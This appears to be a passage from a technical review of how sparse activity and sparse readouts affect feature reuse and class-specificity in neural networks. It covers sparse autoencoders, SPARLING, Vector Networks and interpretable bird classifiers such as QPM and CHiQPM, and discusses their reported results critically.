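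For the coloured shapes, L1 favours a single "red square" unit over separate units for red and square. TopK with k = 2 favours neither, because it does not penalise a second active unit. With k = 1, only the local code, which has one unit for each combination of colour and shape, can reconstruct every picture. On real data, however, one more active unit would nearly always reduce the error. Representing a conjunction with one unit then leaves another of the k active units free to represent something else, so TopK favours conjunctions there too.

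Limiting how often each unit is active also restricts reuse directly. For the coloured shapes, a rate of 10% lets each unit cover ten combinations, as in the compositional code, while a rate of 1% lets it cover only one. The effect of a given rate depends on the number of classes. If there are ten equally common classes, a unit that is active on 5% of images can respond to only one of them. If there are 1,000, the same unit must respond to images from at least 50.

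### From fragments to strokes to global shapes

Makhzani and Frey trained k-sparse autoencoders on the handwritten digits of MNIST and examined the pattern each unit adds to the reconstruction. The patterns were very local with k = 100 and became longer pen strokes with k = 40. With k = 10, they were "too global" and no longer divided the digits into parts, although Makhzani and Frey don't describe them as whole digits.

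In a winner-take-all autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units, the patterns again changed from local fragments to longer strokes to global shapes as the limit became stricter. In a convolutional version, which applies each pattern at every position in the image, a rate of 20% per unit gave useful features, while 5% gave features too rare and varied to divide the digits properly. Ayonrinde and colleagues saw the same trend towards whole digits in their sparse autoencoders.

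Reuse probably fell with each reduction in k, although these results are often taken as support for sparsity because strokes are more meaningful parts than fragments. A small fragment can occur in almost any digit, a long stroke in several, and a global shape in perhaps one or two. The average unit also responds to fewer images as k falls. In a layer of 1,000 units, it is active on 10% of images when k = 100 and on 1% when k = 10. Each digit makes up about 10% of MNIST, so at k = 10 the average unit responds to about a tenth as many images as one class contains, and it could represent one way of writing a single digit.

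Makhzani and Frey judged the patterns by eye and by how well a linear classifier could use the features, so the number of digits per unit is an inference. The classifier did best at moderate sparsity. With 2,000 winner-take-all units at 5% sparsity, its error was 1.20%, compared with 1.35% for the k-sparse autoencoder and 1.60% for an autoencoder trained with noise and dropout (randomly switching off units). However, they turned off the winner-take-all limit before computing the features for the classifier, so it was tested on a less sparse representation than the one they trained.

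Sparsity also failed to make the non-convolutional autoencoder reuse features across positions, which seems like an easy kind of reuse. On photographs of faces, it learned separate units for the same mouth, nose or pair of glasses at different positions. The convolutional version removes this duplication because its architecture shares each pattern across positions.

### Edges, parts and objects

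A network can become sparse without an explicit limit. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, added random noise during training and found that more noise left fewer units active. A unit that usually stays well below its threshold blocks the noise, and noise is unlikely to switch off a unit that rises far above its threshold when it responds. The networks stayed sparse when he later reduced the noise to zero, in both reconstruction and classification.

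When strong noise was added to small colour photographs, many of the units in a layer of 10,000 became detectors of oriented edges or of spots that differ from their surroundings. Olshausen and Field used only 192 basis functions, so learning edges evidently does not require a very small layer. But edges are the simplest features of an image, and the claim about classes mainly concerns the features that come after them.

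In 2009, Lee, Grosse and colleagues introduced convolutional deep belief networks in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*. These networks are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines that apply the same features across the whole image. The researchers used a target firing rate to keep the units sparse. The first layer learned edges, the second learned parts of objects, and the third learned whole objects or large sections of them.

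Lee and colleagues also trained one network on a mixture of faces, cars, aeroplanes and motorbikes. For each feature, they measured the entropy of the object category given that the feature was active, a measure much like Lim and colleagues' class entropy. The entropy fell from layer to layer, so later features were more specific to particular categories.

This result is useful because it comes from measuring reuse across categories within one network. It suggests that sparse training can produce both shared and class-specific features, at different depths. It doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, though, because later layers also take input from larger areas of the image, and a unit that covers only a small patch can hardly represent a whole car.

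### SPARLING and the digits in a circle

*SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) enforced much stricter limits on hidden activity, using tasks whose intermediate steps were known. In the simplest task, the input is a noisy 100-by-100-pixel image of three to six different digits in a rough circle. The network must list the digits anticlockwise, starting with the smallest. It is trained only on images and their correct lists, without labels for the positions or identities of individual digits.

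A layer in the middle of the network has ten channels, each with one activation for every position in the image, for a total of 100,000 activations. An ideal detector would need an average of 4.5 nonzero activations per image, one for each digit, or a density of 0.0045%. SPARLING reached about 0.005% by subtracting a threshold from every activation and setting negative results to zero. It sets each channel's threshold from the recent distribution of that channel's activations rather than learning it by gradient descent.

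When trained at this density from the start, the network got stuck at an error of about 70%. Gupta and colleagues therefore began with a much higher density and multiplied it by 0.75 each time accuracy on separate validation data passed a target. By the end, nearly every activation marked a digit, and each channel stood for one digit. The table compares this network with networks that used an L1 penalty. Output error is the average difference between the predicted and correct lists, and confusion is the share of detected digits that activated the wrong channel, given the best possible matching of channels to digits.

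| Method | Density | Output error | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weight 0.1 | 37% | 0.68% | 50.3% |
| L1, weight 1 | 4.6% | 2.85% | 47.8% |
| L1, weight 2 | 0.021% | 70.3% | 45.7% |
| L1, weight 10 | 0.028% | 73.2% | 33.8% |
| SPARLING | 0.005% | 0.74% | 1.2% |

The L1 network with a density of 37% solved the task as well as SPARLING did, but its channels did not correspond to digits. Stronger L1 penalties made the activity sparser but ruined performance, so those results are weak evidence about the effects of sparsity itself. Training with a target firing rate never brought the density below 0.1%, even with a very large penalty weight.

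Following the SPARLING networks as their density fell gives a cleaner comparison. Confusion dropped substantially, while output error rose somewhat. At two to three times the final density, confusion was often still much higher. Gupta and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by freezing the digit detectors, removing the sparsity limit and retraining only the later part of the network.

This is probably the best evidence among these experiments that sparse activity can produce reusable units. The task allows 32,748 possible lists, and the network composes all of them from ten digit channels. To check that the later part of the network uses the channels this way, Gupta and colleagues changed a detected digit to a different one inside the sparse layer. The output changed correctly in 99.3% of cases.

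However, the architecture had already ruled out the main alternative, units that respond to whole lists or combinations of distant digits, because each activation depends on a window of only 17 by 17 pixels. The layer also has exactly as many channels as there are digits. Sparsity could therefore affect only how the network represented a single digit. With about one activation available per digit, the network learned one channel for each digit, which is a local code for digits. It did not learn strokes that a 1 and a 7 might share, because those would need more activations.

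The lists therefore share units that are specific to digit classes. A strict limit on activity seems to favour the largest pattern that the architecture and the data allow. In this task that happened to be the digit, which is a part the lists can easily share.

Two variations support this reading. When Gupta and colleagues used one threshold for all the channels instead of one each, some channels came to represent several digits and confusion rose. Counting the digits per channel would have suggested more reuse, although the channels had only become polysemantic. In another task, the network had to produce the code for images of mathematical formulas, and its sparse layer had 32 channels, more than there were symbols. Some symbols appear to have acquired separate channels for their small and large forms. The spare channels led to splitting, as in the sparse autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues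 studied.

The formula task also showed a limit of learning parts from the final output alone. The network never recognised fraction bars and only sometimes recognised parentheses, because it could usually produce the right answer without them. A third task used recordings of five to ten spoken digits. The digit detectors had an error of 5.4% on the speakers used in training and 8.0% on new ones, compared with 0.6% and 4.3% for detectors trained directly on labelled digits.

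### What the identifiability theorem guarantees

Gupta and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a network with a low output error must have found the true intermediate symbols, which they call motifs. The network's density must equal the true density, and each detector must see only a small window. There are three further assumptions:

- Motifs are far enough apart that their neighbourhoods do not overlap.
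- The appearance of each motif is independent of where it is and of the other motifs, so its position and type contain everything the output depends on.
- Deleting or changing a motif often enough produces another plausible input with a different correct output.

The last assumption has a strength α between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the data it covers. The fraction bars show what happens when this assumption fails. The independence assumption fails for many real objects, since a bird's beak and wings tend to match in colour and style.

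The theorem bounds the error in the motifs by a constant K times the output error, with

K = 16 m² w n(n − 1) ÷ (d α²)

For the digits in a circle, each image contains at most m = 6 digits, with an average of d = 4.5. There are n = 10 types of digit, and the neighbourhood w contains 33 × 33, or 1,089, positions. Even with α = 1, K is about 12.5 million, so the theorem would guarantee something only if the network made fewer than one mistake in 12.5 million images. Gupta and colleagues also note that their spacing assumption, taken literally, excludes some of their own tasks. The theorem explains why motifs can be recoverable in principle, but the evidence that SPARLING works comes from the experiments.

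Another reason for caution is that the circle task's data are well suited to the theory. Its images are randomly generated in unlimited numbers, so the digits occur in many different combinations. Gupta and colleagues also tested SPARLING on finding where proteins bind to RNA, a real biological problem that violates their assumptions. It did better than chance but could not identify the binding sites precisely.

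### Vector Networks and composed digits

Vector Networks, which Pokel and Grewe (2026), in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, introduced in May 2026, aim directly at reusing learned components in new combinations. Each layer has a library of "weight atoms". An atom pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its activity determines how much it contributes. For each input, the network searches for the activities g that minimise

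½‖x − Sg‖² + λ‖g‖₁ + ½‖h − Ug‖²

Here x is the input to the layer, S contains the atoms' input patterns, U contains their output patterns, and h is a target from the layer above. The L1 term sets most activities to zero, and training changes only the active atoms. The activities vary from one input to the next, so the sparsity is in the activity even though the atoms consist of weights.

Pokel and Grewe trained the Vector Network to reconstruct single MNIST digits, then tested it on corrupted images and on images that combined several digits, for instance by adding or subtracting them. In the hardest conditions, its error was about a tenth that of ordinary autoencoders. Autoencoders with the same sparsity did worse than the Vector Network on both single digits and combinations, and Pokel and Grewe conclude that sparsity alone does not explain the advantage.

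Sparse activity by itself helped little in another of their experiments, which allows a direct comparison between a sparse and a denser autoencoder. The models were trained on simple curves, such as sine waves and single bumps, and tested on combinations of them. On sums of curves, the sparse autoencoder had a mean squared error of 0.27 and the denser one 0.34. On more complicated combinations, the errors were 0.37 and 0.43. A three-layer Vector Network had errors of 0.0002 and 0.004 on the same two tests. When the models had to predict a hidden final section of the complicated curves, the sparse autoencoder's small advantage disappeared (1.51 against 1.49).

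Unlike these autoencoders, the Vector Network receives feedback from higher layers and searches for the best activities over many steps instead of computing them in a single pass. The search may account for much of the gain, since Klindt and colleagues identified simple encoders as a weakness of sparse autoencoders.

Success on added digits is also weak evidence for shared parts. Reconstruction from the atoms is linear, so if one set of activities rebuilds a 3 and another rebuilds a 5, their sum rebuilds the two digits on top of each other. The network could pass this test even if every atom were a template for a whole digit and the 3 and the 5 shared no strokes. The test shows that the network can combine what it has learned, but finding shared strokes would require checking which atoms are active on which digits.

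Pokel and Grewe measured how many atoms are active at each depth, partly by counting the atoms needed to reach 95% of the variance that a layer finally explains. This number was smaller in higher layers. They describe this as the intended result, and their settings help to produce it, since the L1 weight typically increases with depth and the top layer can have a fixed limit on active atoms. The trend would fit a progression from strokes to digits, as in the networks of Lee and colleagues, but it could equally reflect the stronger penalty.

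### Training for class-specific units

Some researchers instead use sparsity to limit how many classes share a feature. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, wanted each filter in an image classifier to respond to only one class or a few. They added a gate for each class-filter pair. During part of training, a filter's activation can pass only if its gate for the image's true class is open, and a penalty keeps most gates closed.

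Each image then has few usable filters, so its activity is sparse, and each filter serves few classes. Liang and colleagues consider this more interpretable, because a filter that belongs to one class is easy to label. Their method penalises the sharing of filters directly, so it does not contradict the results on strokes. It shows that a classifier can have sparse activity and very little reuse, and that not everyone who wants interpretable networks wants shared parts.

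Whether class-specific units are good for accuracy is a separate question, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020) addressed in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They calculated a selectivity index for each unit,

(highest class average − average over the other classes) ÷ (sum of the two)

and added it to the training objective, with a sign that either rewarded or punished selectivity. Rewarding it reduced accuracy in all the networks and datasets they tried. Punishing it raised accuracy by over two percentage points for one network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy.

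These experiments suggest that a classifier does not need class-specific units. They are weaker evidence that networks use detectors for parts that classes share, because the selectivity index barely distinguishes such detectors from class-specific units. A unit that is equally active on 20 of 200 classes and silent on the rest has an index of 0.83, close to the maximum of 1. A unit has an index near zero only if its average activity is almost the same on every class, which would not be true of a detector for red beaks. Penalizing selectivity therefore discourages shared-part detectors as well as class detectors, and probably favours dense codes.

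Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity and measured accuracy. To test the claim about sparsity, researchers would instead need to change L0 in a classifier, keep the number of units fixed and measure how many classes use each unit. Repeating this with wider and narrower layers would separate the effect of sparse activity from the effect of having too few units.

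## Image classifiers limited to a few features per class

Most researchers who want an image classifier's decisions to be explainable limit how many features the readout uses for each class, without limiting the activations. This keeps the explanation of each decision small, but how much classes share features depends on the total number of features, which differs greatly among the main designs.

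These classifiers are usually tested on CUB-2011, a set of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes such as eye colour. An ordinary ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and a dense readout, classifies 86.6% of the test images correctly. Norrenbrock and colleagues ran most of the competing designs on the same images when they introduced their own, QPM. Their figures allow the designs to be compared, although they come from the developers of one of them.

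### From separate prototypes to a common pool

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each class ten prototypes of its own, or 2,000 for 200 bird species. Species can't share prototypes, so if two species have the same red eye, the network needs a separate red-eye prototype for each. It is therefore unsurprising that reviewers found many near-identical prototypes in ProtoPNet.

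Rymarczyk and colleagues loosened this restriction in two steps. Their ProtoPShare (2021) merges similar prototypes so that several classes can use the same one. ProtoPool (2022) starts with a common pool and learns a soft assignment, in which training gradually adjusts how strongly each prototype belongs to each class. In the QPM comparison, ProtoPool used 202 prototypes for the 200 species and was 79.4% accurate. This accuracy may understate ProtoPool's performance, because Norrenbrock and colleagues could not reproduce its published results even with the same kind of pretraining.

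A model with a small pool of features can still use many of them for each class. ProtoPool's final layer has a weight from every prototype to every class, so Norrenbrock and colleagues count 202 features per class. PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains its final layer to be sparse. On the 200 bird species, it reached 82.0% accuracy with about 12 features per class and 731 in total, so the average feature served 200 × 12 ÷ 731, or about 3.3 species. PIP-Net allows classes to share features but does not require it, since the only pressure on its final layer is towards fewer connections.

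### Sparse readouts for existing features

Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features fixed and replaced only its final layer with a sparse one. Their program, glm-saga, fits a series of linear classifiers, gradually weakening the penalty on the weights, and the researcher picks the one with the desired number of connections. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, credit Wong and colleagues with showing that people's understanding matches a sparse model's decisions better than a dense model's.

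At five features per class, this method loses a lot of accuracy. It reaches 78.0% on the birds and 58.0% on ImageNet, where the dense network reaches 76.1%. Classes also share few features in the readout. The bird classifier uses 809 features, and each connects to only 1.2 species on average.

Wong and colleagues also found that classes that share more features are confused more often, which suggests that reuse has a cost. The QPM for ImageNet shows how this can happen. Its Rottweilers and Dobermans differ only in their head features, and each class score is the sum of five activations, so the four shared ones cancel in a comparison:

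Rottweiler score − Doberman score = activation of the Rottweiler head feature − activation of the Doberman head feature

If something hides the dog's head, both activations are small and the classifier has almost no evidence to use. Norrenbrock and colleagues show photographs that it misclassifies for this reason. They consider these errors something of an advantage, because a person who knows the explanation can predict them.

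However, similar classes share more features and are also harder to tell apart, so the correlation does not prove that sharing causes the confusion. A dense network would also struggle to classify an image of a Doberman that doesn't show its head. To test whether sharing is the cause, an experiment would have to force similar classes to share more features and measure whether accuracy falls. CHiQPM, a later version of QPM, comes close to such an experiment.

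### Five features out of fifty

The SLDD-Model, from *Take 5*, limits both the number of features per class and the total. Training has four steps:

- Train an ordinary dense network with an additional loss that encourages its features to respond to different places in the image.
- Select 50 features by running a version of glm-saga that adds one at a time.
- Fit a sparse readout with an average of five features per class.
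- Keep that readout fixed and train the rest of the network further, so that the features adapt to it.

The additional loss, called the feature diversity loss, takes the highest value among the features' activation maps at each position and adds these values up. The sum is five times as large when five equally strong features each respond to a different spot as when they all respond to the same one. This rewards a classifier for using separate detectors for a bird's beak, wing and tail instead of several detectors for the whole bird. Any part-like features in these models may therefore result as much from this loss as from sparsity.

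*Take 5* also reports a version that chooses its five features per class from all features instead of from 50. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of limiting each class to five features from the effect of making all classes share a pool of 50. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Dense readout | Five per class, from 2,048 | Five per class, from 50 |
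|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| CUB-2011 birds | 200 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| NABirds | 555 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 72.8 |

Using only five features per class barely lowers accuracy once the features have adapted. On ImageNet, accuracy rises slightly, perhaps because of the extra training. Shrinking the pool of features lowers accuracy by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points, with the largest drop on ImageNet, where each of the 50 features is used by 100 classes on average. Training only for accuracy and small local explanations therefore doesn't push a network to drop its spare features, so the researcher has to remove them.

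Q-SENN, from 2024, keeps the same limits but restricts each weight to one of three values, a positive number, its negative, or zero. It also refits the readout several times during the final training. Both models fix only the average number of features per class, so some classes get more than five and others fewer. The SLDD-Model repeatedly represents a class by one feature with a positive weight and one with a very negative weight, a short description from which a reader learns little about the class.

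### How QPM chooses and assigns features

QPM stands for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model. It replaces the gradual selection with a single optimisation problem that picks the features and assigns them to classes at the same time. Let s_d be 1 if the model keeps feature d and 0 otherwise, and let w_cd be 1 if it assigns feature d to class c. Norrenbrock and colleagues maximise

Σ_c Σ_d a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ_d Σ_e r_de s_d s_e + Σ_d b_d s_d

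Here a_cd is the correlation, over the training images, between the activation of feature d and whether the image belongs to class c. The penalty r_de is high if features d and e correlate with the same classes, which discourages duplicates. The bonus b_d favours features whose activity is concentrated in a small area of the image.

The solution must also keep exactly 50 features, assign exactly five to each class, and never give two classes the same five. There are no other weights, so a class's score is the sum of its five features' activations. The assignment then stays fixed while the features adapt to it over another 40 rounds of training on the bird images.

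The problem has over 400,000 yes-or-no variables for the bird images. The researchers solve a slightly relaxed version in under four hours, or about 11 hours for ImageNet. Finding the exact optimum doesn't seem to matter much, since a three-day search found solutions that were 0.5% better by the formula but gave classifiers that were 0.1 percentage points less accurate.

Nothing in these conditions sets a minimum number of classes for each feature. The average must be 20 species, but one feature could in principle serve a single species while another serves 39. A small calculation shows why the correlation term discourages this. Suppose a feature is equally active on k of 200 equally common classes and silent on the rest. Its correlation with each of the k classes is

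√[(1 − k/200) ÷ (k × (1 − 1/200))]

For k = 20 the correlation is 0.21, so assigning the feature to all 20 classes adds 4.25 to the objective, and two such features add 8.5. One feature assigned to a single class (correlation 1) and another assigned to 39 classes also use 40 connections in total, but they add only 6.6. With a fixed pool of 50 features, the solver therefore tends to spread the classes evenly.

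If the number of features were unlimited, the correlation term would favour class detectors over shared features, because each connection to a perfect class detector adds 1 to it, while each connection to a feature shared by 20 classes adds 0.21. The penalty on duplicates would still discourage giving one class five detectors. The preference for sharing comes from the shortage of units, as it does with L0 and L1 in the theory of sparse activity.

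### Making the activity sparse as well

All of these models have a sparse readout, but their features can be active on any image. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds sparse activity. Its model differs from QPM in three main ways.

CHiQPM requires more overlap between similar classes than QPM does. For the birds, the researchers take the 100 pairs of species whose correlations with the dense network's features are most similar, and require at least 100 pairs to share four of their five features. CHiQPM also applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the value of a feature that is absent from the image can be exactly zero. In QPM, such a feature still has a low value that affects the scores.

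The remaining change is the feature grounding loss. For an image of a known class, it is

loss = −(average activation of the class's 5 features − average activation of the other 45) ÷ highest activation

Training lowers this loss by strengthening the features assigned to the class and weakening all the others. In all the main experiments, a programming mistake gave the other 45 features twice the intended influence. The researchers repeated some of these experiments without the mistake and found a negligible difference.

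This loss comes from how ordinary training treats classes that share features. In both the bird annotations and the model, the Bronzed Cowbird differs from the Shiny Cowbird by its red eye. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird a probability of 0.6 for the right species and 0.4 for the Shiny Cowbird. Strengthening a feature that both species share raises both scores. The benefit of raising the right species' score (0.4) exactly cancels the harm of raising the wrong one's (0.4), so the training signal for that feature is zero and the whole signal goes to the red-eye feature.

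At typical activations on the bird images, the signal for the distinguishing feature is about 4,000 times as large as the signal for the shared ones. This pushes the red-eye feature to respond to anything that identifies a Bronzed Cowbird, even if it is unrelated to eyes. Sharing four features can therefore turn the fifth into a class detector. The feature grounding loss counteracts this by giving all five features the same signal.

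The feature grounding loss reduces the share of features that are non-zero on a typical test image from 39.9% to 22.3%, or from about 20 of 50 to about 11. An L1 penalty on all features reduced the share only to 31.3% before accuracy suffered. Applying the penalty only to the features that do not belong to the image's class reduced it to 26.4%, with a small loss of accuracy.

As activity became sparser, the features also matched the bird annotations better. To score a feature, Norrenbrock and colleagues take the difference between its average activation on images with and without an attribute, divide it by the feature's overall average, and keep the result for the best-matching attribute. The mean score rose from 3.0 to 3.8 with the new loss, and was 3.4 and 3.6 with the two L1 versions.

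The score rises when features are active less often, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that sparse activity produces more primitive features. A feature that is either on or off and matches some attribute perfectly scores 2.5 if it is on in 40% of images and about 4.5 if it is on in 22%. The measured rise is smaller than this difference, so sparser activity could account for all of it without any improvement in what the features detect.

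### Accuracy and interpretability scores

The table compares the models on ResNet-50. Each cell gives the percentage for the birds, then for ImageNet. Structural grounding has no ImageNet figure because it uses the bird annotations.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Class-Independence | Contrastiveness | Structural grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 86.6 / 76.1 | 98.0 / 99.4 | 74.4 / 71.6 | 34.0 |
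| glm-saga, five per class | 78.0 / 58.0 | 97.8 / 99.4 | 74.0 / 71.7 | 2.5 |
| ProtoPool | 79.4 / – | 96.9 / – | 76.7 / – | 13.9 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 / – | 75.6 / – | 99.5 / – | 6.7 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 / 72.7 | 96.2 / 98.6 | 87.2 / 93.4 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 / 74.3 | 95.5 / 98.7 | 93.0 / 92.6 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 85.1 / 74.2 | 97.0 / 99.1 | 96.0 / 89.3 | 47.9 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 / 75.3 | 94.1 / 98.7 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 75.0 |

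A classifier with 50 features can evidently come within about one percentage point of the accuracy of a network with 2,048. CHiQPM is slightly more accurate than QPM, although it forces similar species to share more features. This is some evidence against the idea that sharing itself causes confusion, but the ReLU and the new loss may have hidden a small drop in accuracy. When the researchers required even more pairs of species to share four features, accuracy began to fall slightly. They suspect that some of the additional pairs did not have four parts in common.

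Subtracting Class-Independence from 100 gives the average share of a feature's activity that falls on its main class. That share is 2.0% for the dense network, 3.0% for QPM, 5.9% for CHiQPM and 24.4% for PIP-Net. A feature that was equally active on its 20 assigned species and inactive on all others would have a Class-Independence of 95%, although the CHiQPM paper gives 90%. CHiQPM's 94.1% is therefore close to the value expected if every feature followed its assignment exactly.

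By this score, CHiQPM's features are more class-specific than QPM's, which are more class-specific than the dense network's. Without the ReLU and the feature grounding loss, CHiQPM scores 96.7%. Part of the difference comes from the ReLU, because small activations on irrelevant images no longer make a feature look widely shared. The score provides no evidence that sparser activity increased reuse, and an increase was hardly possible because the assignment had already fixed the average at 20 species per feature.

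Contrastiveness measures whether a feature is clearly on or off. The researchers fit two bell curves to the feature's activations over all images and subtract their overlap from 1. A high score makes an explanation easier to read, because a person can tell whether the model found the red eye. But it doesn't mean that classes share parts, as the 99.5% for PIP-Net shows. Much of CHiQPM's near-perfect score also comes from the ReLU, which sets most inactive values to exactly zero and makes one of the two curves extremely narrow.

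Structural grounding comes closer to measuring meaningful reuse. It takes the 25 pairs of species with the most similar annotations and divides the model's similarity for these pairs by the similarity of their annotations. In QPM, the similarity of two classes is the number of features they share divided by five. Random sets of five out of 50 features share half a feature on average, which would give a score of about 10%. QPM's 47.9% corresponds to roughly two or three shared features per pair, and CHiQPM's 75.0% to between three and four. The highest possible score is not much above 80%, because two classes may share at most four of their five features.

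Species that look alike to people share features in these models far more often than they would by chance. CHiQPM's higher score comes partly from its rule that similar species must share four features. But CHiQPM chooses the similar pairs from the dense network's activations, without using the annotations, so the agreement with human judgement is still informative.

For ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues used CLIP's similarity between class names in place of annotations. QPM scored 34.5%, the SLDD-Model 36.9% and the dense network 17.9%. The measure is crude, as they point out, and CLIP gives "hog" and "tank" a higher similarity score than "Rottweiler" and "Doberman".

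### Does a small total prevent class-specific features?

Norrenbrock and colleagues argue for a small pool of features. They claim that limiting only the number of features per class makes features class-specific, and that a small pool prevents this.

PIP-Net is their main example of a model with few features per class and many in total. Some of its features have 99% of their activity on one species, and its Class-Independence is far below that of the other models. But the average PIP-Net feature has only about a quarter of its activity on its main species, which is roughly what one would expect if each feature is used for 3.3 species, so "class detector" is too strong a description of it. PIP-Net also differs from QPM in its architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features.

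The sparse readouts of Wong and colleagues use five features per class and 809 in total, yet Class-Independence is still 97.8%. This is because glm-saga does not change the features, which already responded to many species in the dense network. A sparse readout can make features class-specific only if training continues afterwards, so that the features adapt to the readout.

Comparing classes within the same model gives better evidence. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained a version of QPM that averaged five features per class instead of requiring exactly five. In both this version and Q-SENN, classes with fewer features tended to have less general ones. All these models had 50 features in total, so the size of the pool cannot explain the difference. The pattern makes sense if a class with only one or two features depends more on each of them to identify it. Requiring exactly five features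 per class also raised accuracy on the birds from 84.3% to 85.1%.

Changing the number of features per class for the whole model has a similar effect. With ten features per class instead of five, still out of 50, explanations are longer, but the average feature is used for 40 species instead of 20. Class-Independence on the birds rose from 97.0% to 98.1%, and accuracy from 85.1% to 85.7%. Norrenbrock and colleagues also report that features become less general when the total exceeds 50, with hardly any gain in accuracy.

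The most direct test would compare two models that differ only in their total number of features. *Take 5* contains nearly such a pair, two SLDD-Models that use five features per class, from a total of 2,048 in one and 50 in the other. Their accuracies show how much accuracy is lost with the smaller total, but not how class-specific the features have become. Measuring Class-Independence for both models after the final training would answer much of that question.

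There is evidence that features can also become class-specific without any limit on the readout. PyTorch offers two versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, both with dense readouts. Class-Independence is 99.4% in the older version and 92.6% in the newer one, for which glm-saga can reach 66% accuracy with only 1.1 features per class. Something in the newer training procedure evidently made the features much more class-specific.

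Norrenbrock and colleagues started QPM from the older network for this reason, so some of the sharing in QPM was already there before its training began. The final training changes the features only moderately, since their activations before and after it have an average correlation of 0.855 for QPM and 0.776 for CHiQPM. QPM seems to select shared features that the dense network already had and then adjust them to their assigned classes. It would be useful to know how well the method works when it starts from the class-specific network.

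The evidence supports weaker versions of both claims. Using fewer features per class makes the features more class-specific when they can adapt. Having a small total number of features raises the average number of classes that must use each one, regardless of what the features respond to.

### Shared parts or lists of classes

A feature that QPM assigns to 20 species has to be active on all of them and preferably on no others. It could do this by detecting a part that the 20 species share or by being polysemantic, and both can give the same class scores and the same Class-Independence. CHiQPM's feature grounding loss doesn't distinguish between them either, because it depends only on the class label and not on whether the part is visible.

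Requiring exactly five features per class could encourage polysemantic features. If a species has only four of the 50 parts that the model represents, the solver must still give it a fifth feature. Further training will then make that feature respond to something about the species, even if this is unrelated to the feature's meaning for other species.

Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that QPM learns polysemantic features. They suggest that the features are "locally monosemantic, while being globally polysemantic", so that a feature has one meaning among similar classes and different meanings elsewhere. They reason that a second meaning does little harm if it belongs to a class that is never a likely alternative. If a feature responds to red eyes in cowbirds and to something else in gulls, the model will seldom mistake a cowbird for a gull, because the other four features differ.

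They tested this on the feature that separates the Bronzed from the Shiny Cowbird. Among images of just these two species, the feature's activation was higher by almost four times its mean when the annotations recorded a red eye. As they included less similar species, the connection with red eyes weakened, and over the whole dataset the feature was no longer sensitive to them. This result fits their suggestion well, but it covers only one feature in one model.

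The main visual evidence that features are general comes from the CHiQPM paper. For two models, Norrenbrock and colleagues show the features of the Shiny Cowbird and the Arctic Tern on images of all the species that share all but one feature with them. The features respond to the same body part across species. For one of the models, they also include images of several ravens. These pictures show that the features don't just detect a single species.

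However, the selection consists almost entirely of classes that the model represents similarly. If a feature has one meaning among similar classes but several across all classes, it would look consistent in this selection. A stronger test would take the 20 species assigned to a feature and check whether it responds to the same part in those that share the fewest other features. In one explanation for ImageNet, QPM represents the Black and Tan Coonhound partly by a neck feature that it also assigns to pandas or bears. This could reflect a real similarity of fur or shape, or an unrelated second meaning.

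Norrenbrock and colleagues note that the problem is probably worse on ImageNet, where each feature is used for 100 classes on average. They add that some activation maps on ImageNet do not reliably highlight what a feature responds to. For example, much of one feature's activation is consistently on the same patch of the image, whatever the image shows. They also say that good measures of polysemanticity are missing and that they did not test the explanations on people.

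This affects how much smaller the global explanation is. A person who wants to understand a QPM for birds has to learn 50 features instead of 2,048. If each of the 50 has three unrelated meanings, the person has to learn 150 meanings and which of them apply to which species. That is still far less to learn than for the dense network, whose features may also be polysemantic, but it is not the same as describing 200 species with 50 parts.

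When CHiQPM is uncertain, it can still use the shared features to output a group of classes instead of one. The group consists of the classes that agree with its best guess on the most active features. The table shows the results for the birds.

| Features that must agree | Average number of species listed | Correct species is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 91.6% |
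| 4 | 1.5 | 89.5% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 85.3% |

If a bird's eye is hidden, the classifier might answer "one of these black birds", which is more helpful than naming the wrong species. Features only need to have one meaning among similar species for this, which is also what the evidence supports best.

TravelingBirds, a modified version of the bird dataset, tests new combinations of bird and background, much as Waterbirds does. Every training image of a species has a background from one kind of place, and in the test images the backgrounds are mixed up. Norrenbrock and colleagues report these accuracies for images that were not cropped to the bird:

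| Classifier | Accuracy with unfamiliar backgrounds |
|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 33.8% |
| glm-saga, five per class | 35.6% |
| PIP-Net | 59.4% |
| SLDD-Model | 62.6% |
| QPM | 64.7% |
| Q-SENN | 67.0% |
| QPM, favouring features near the centre | 68.9% |

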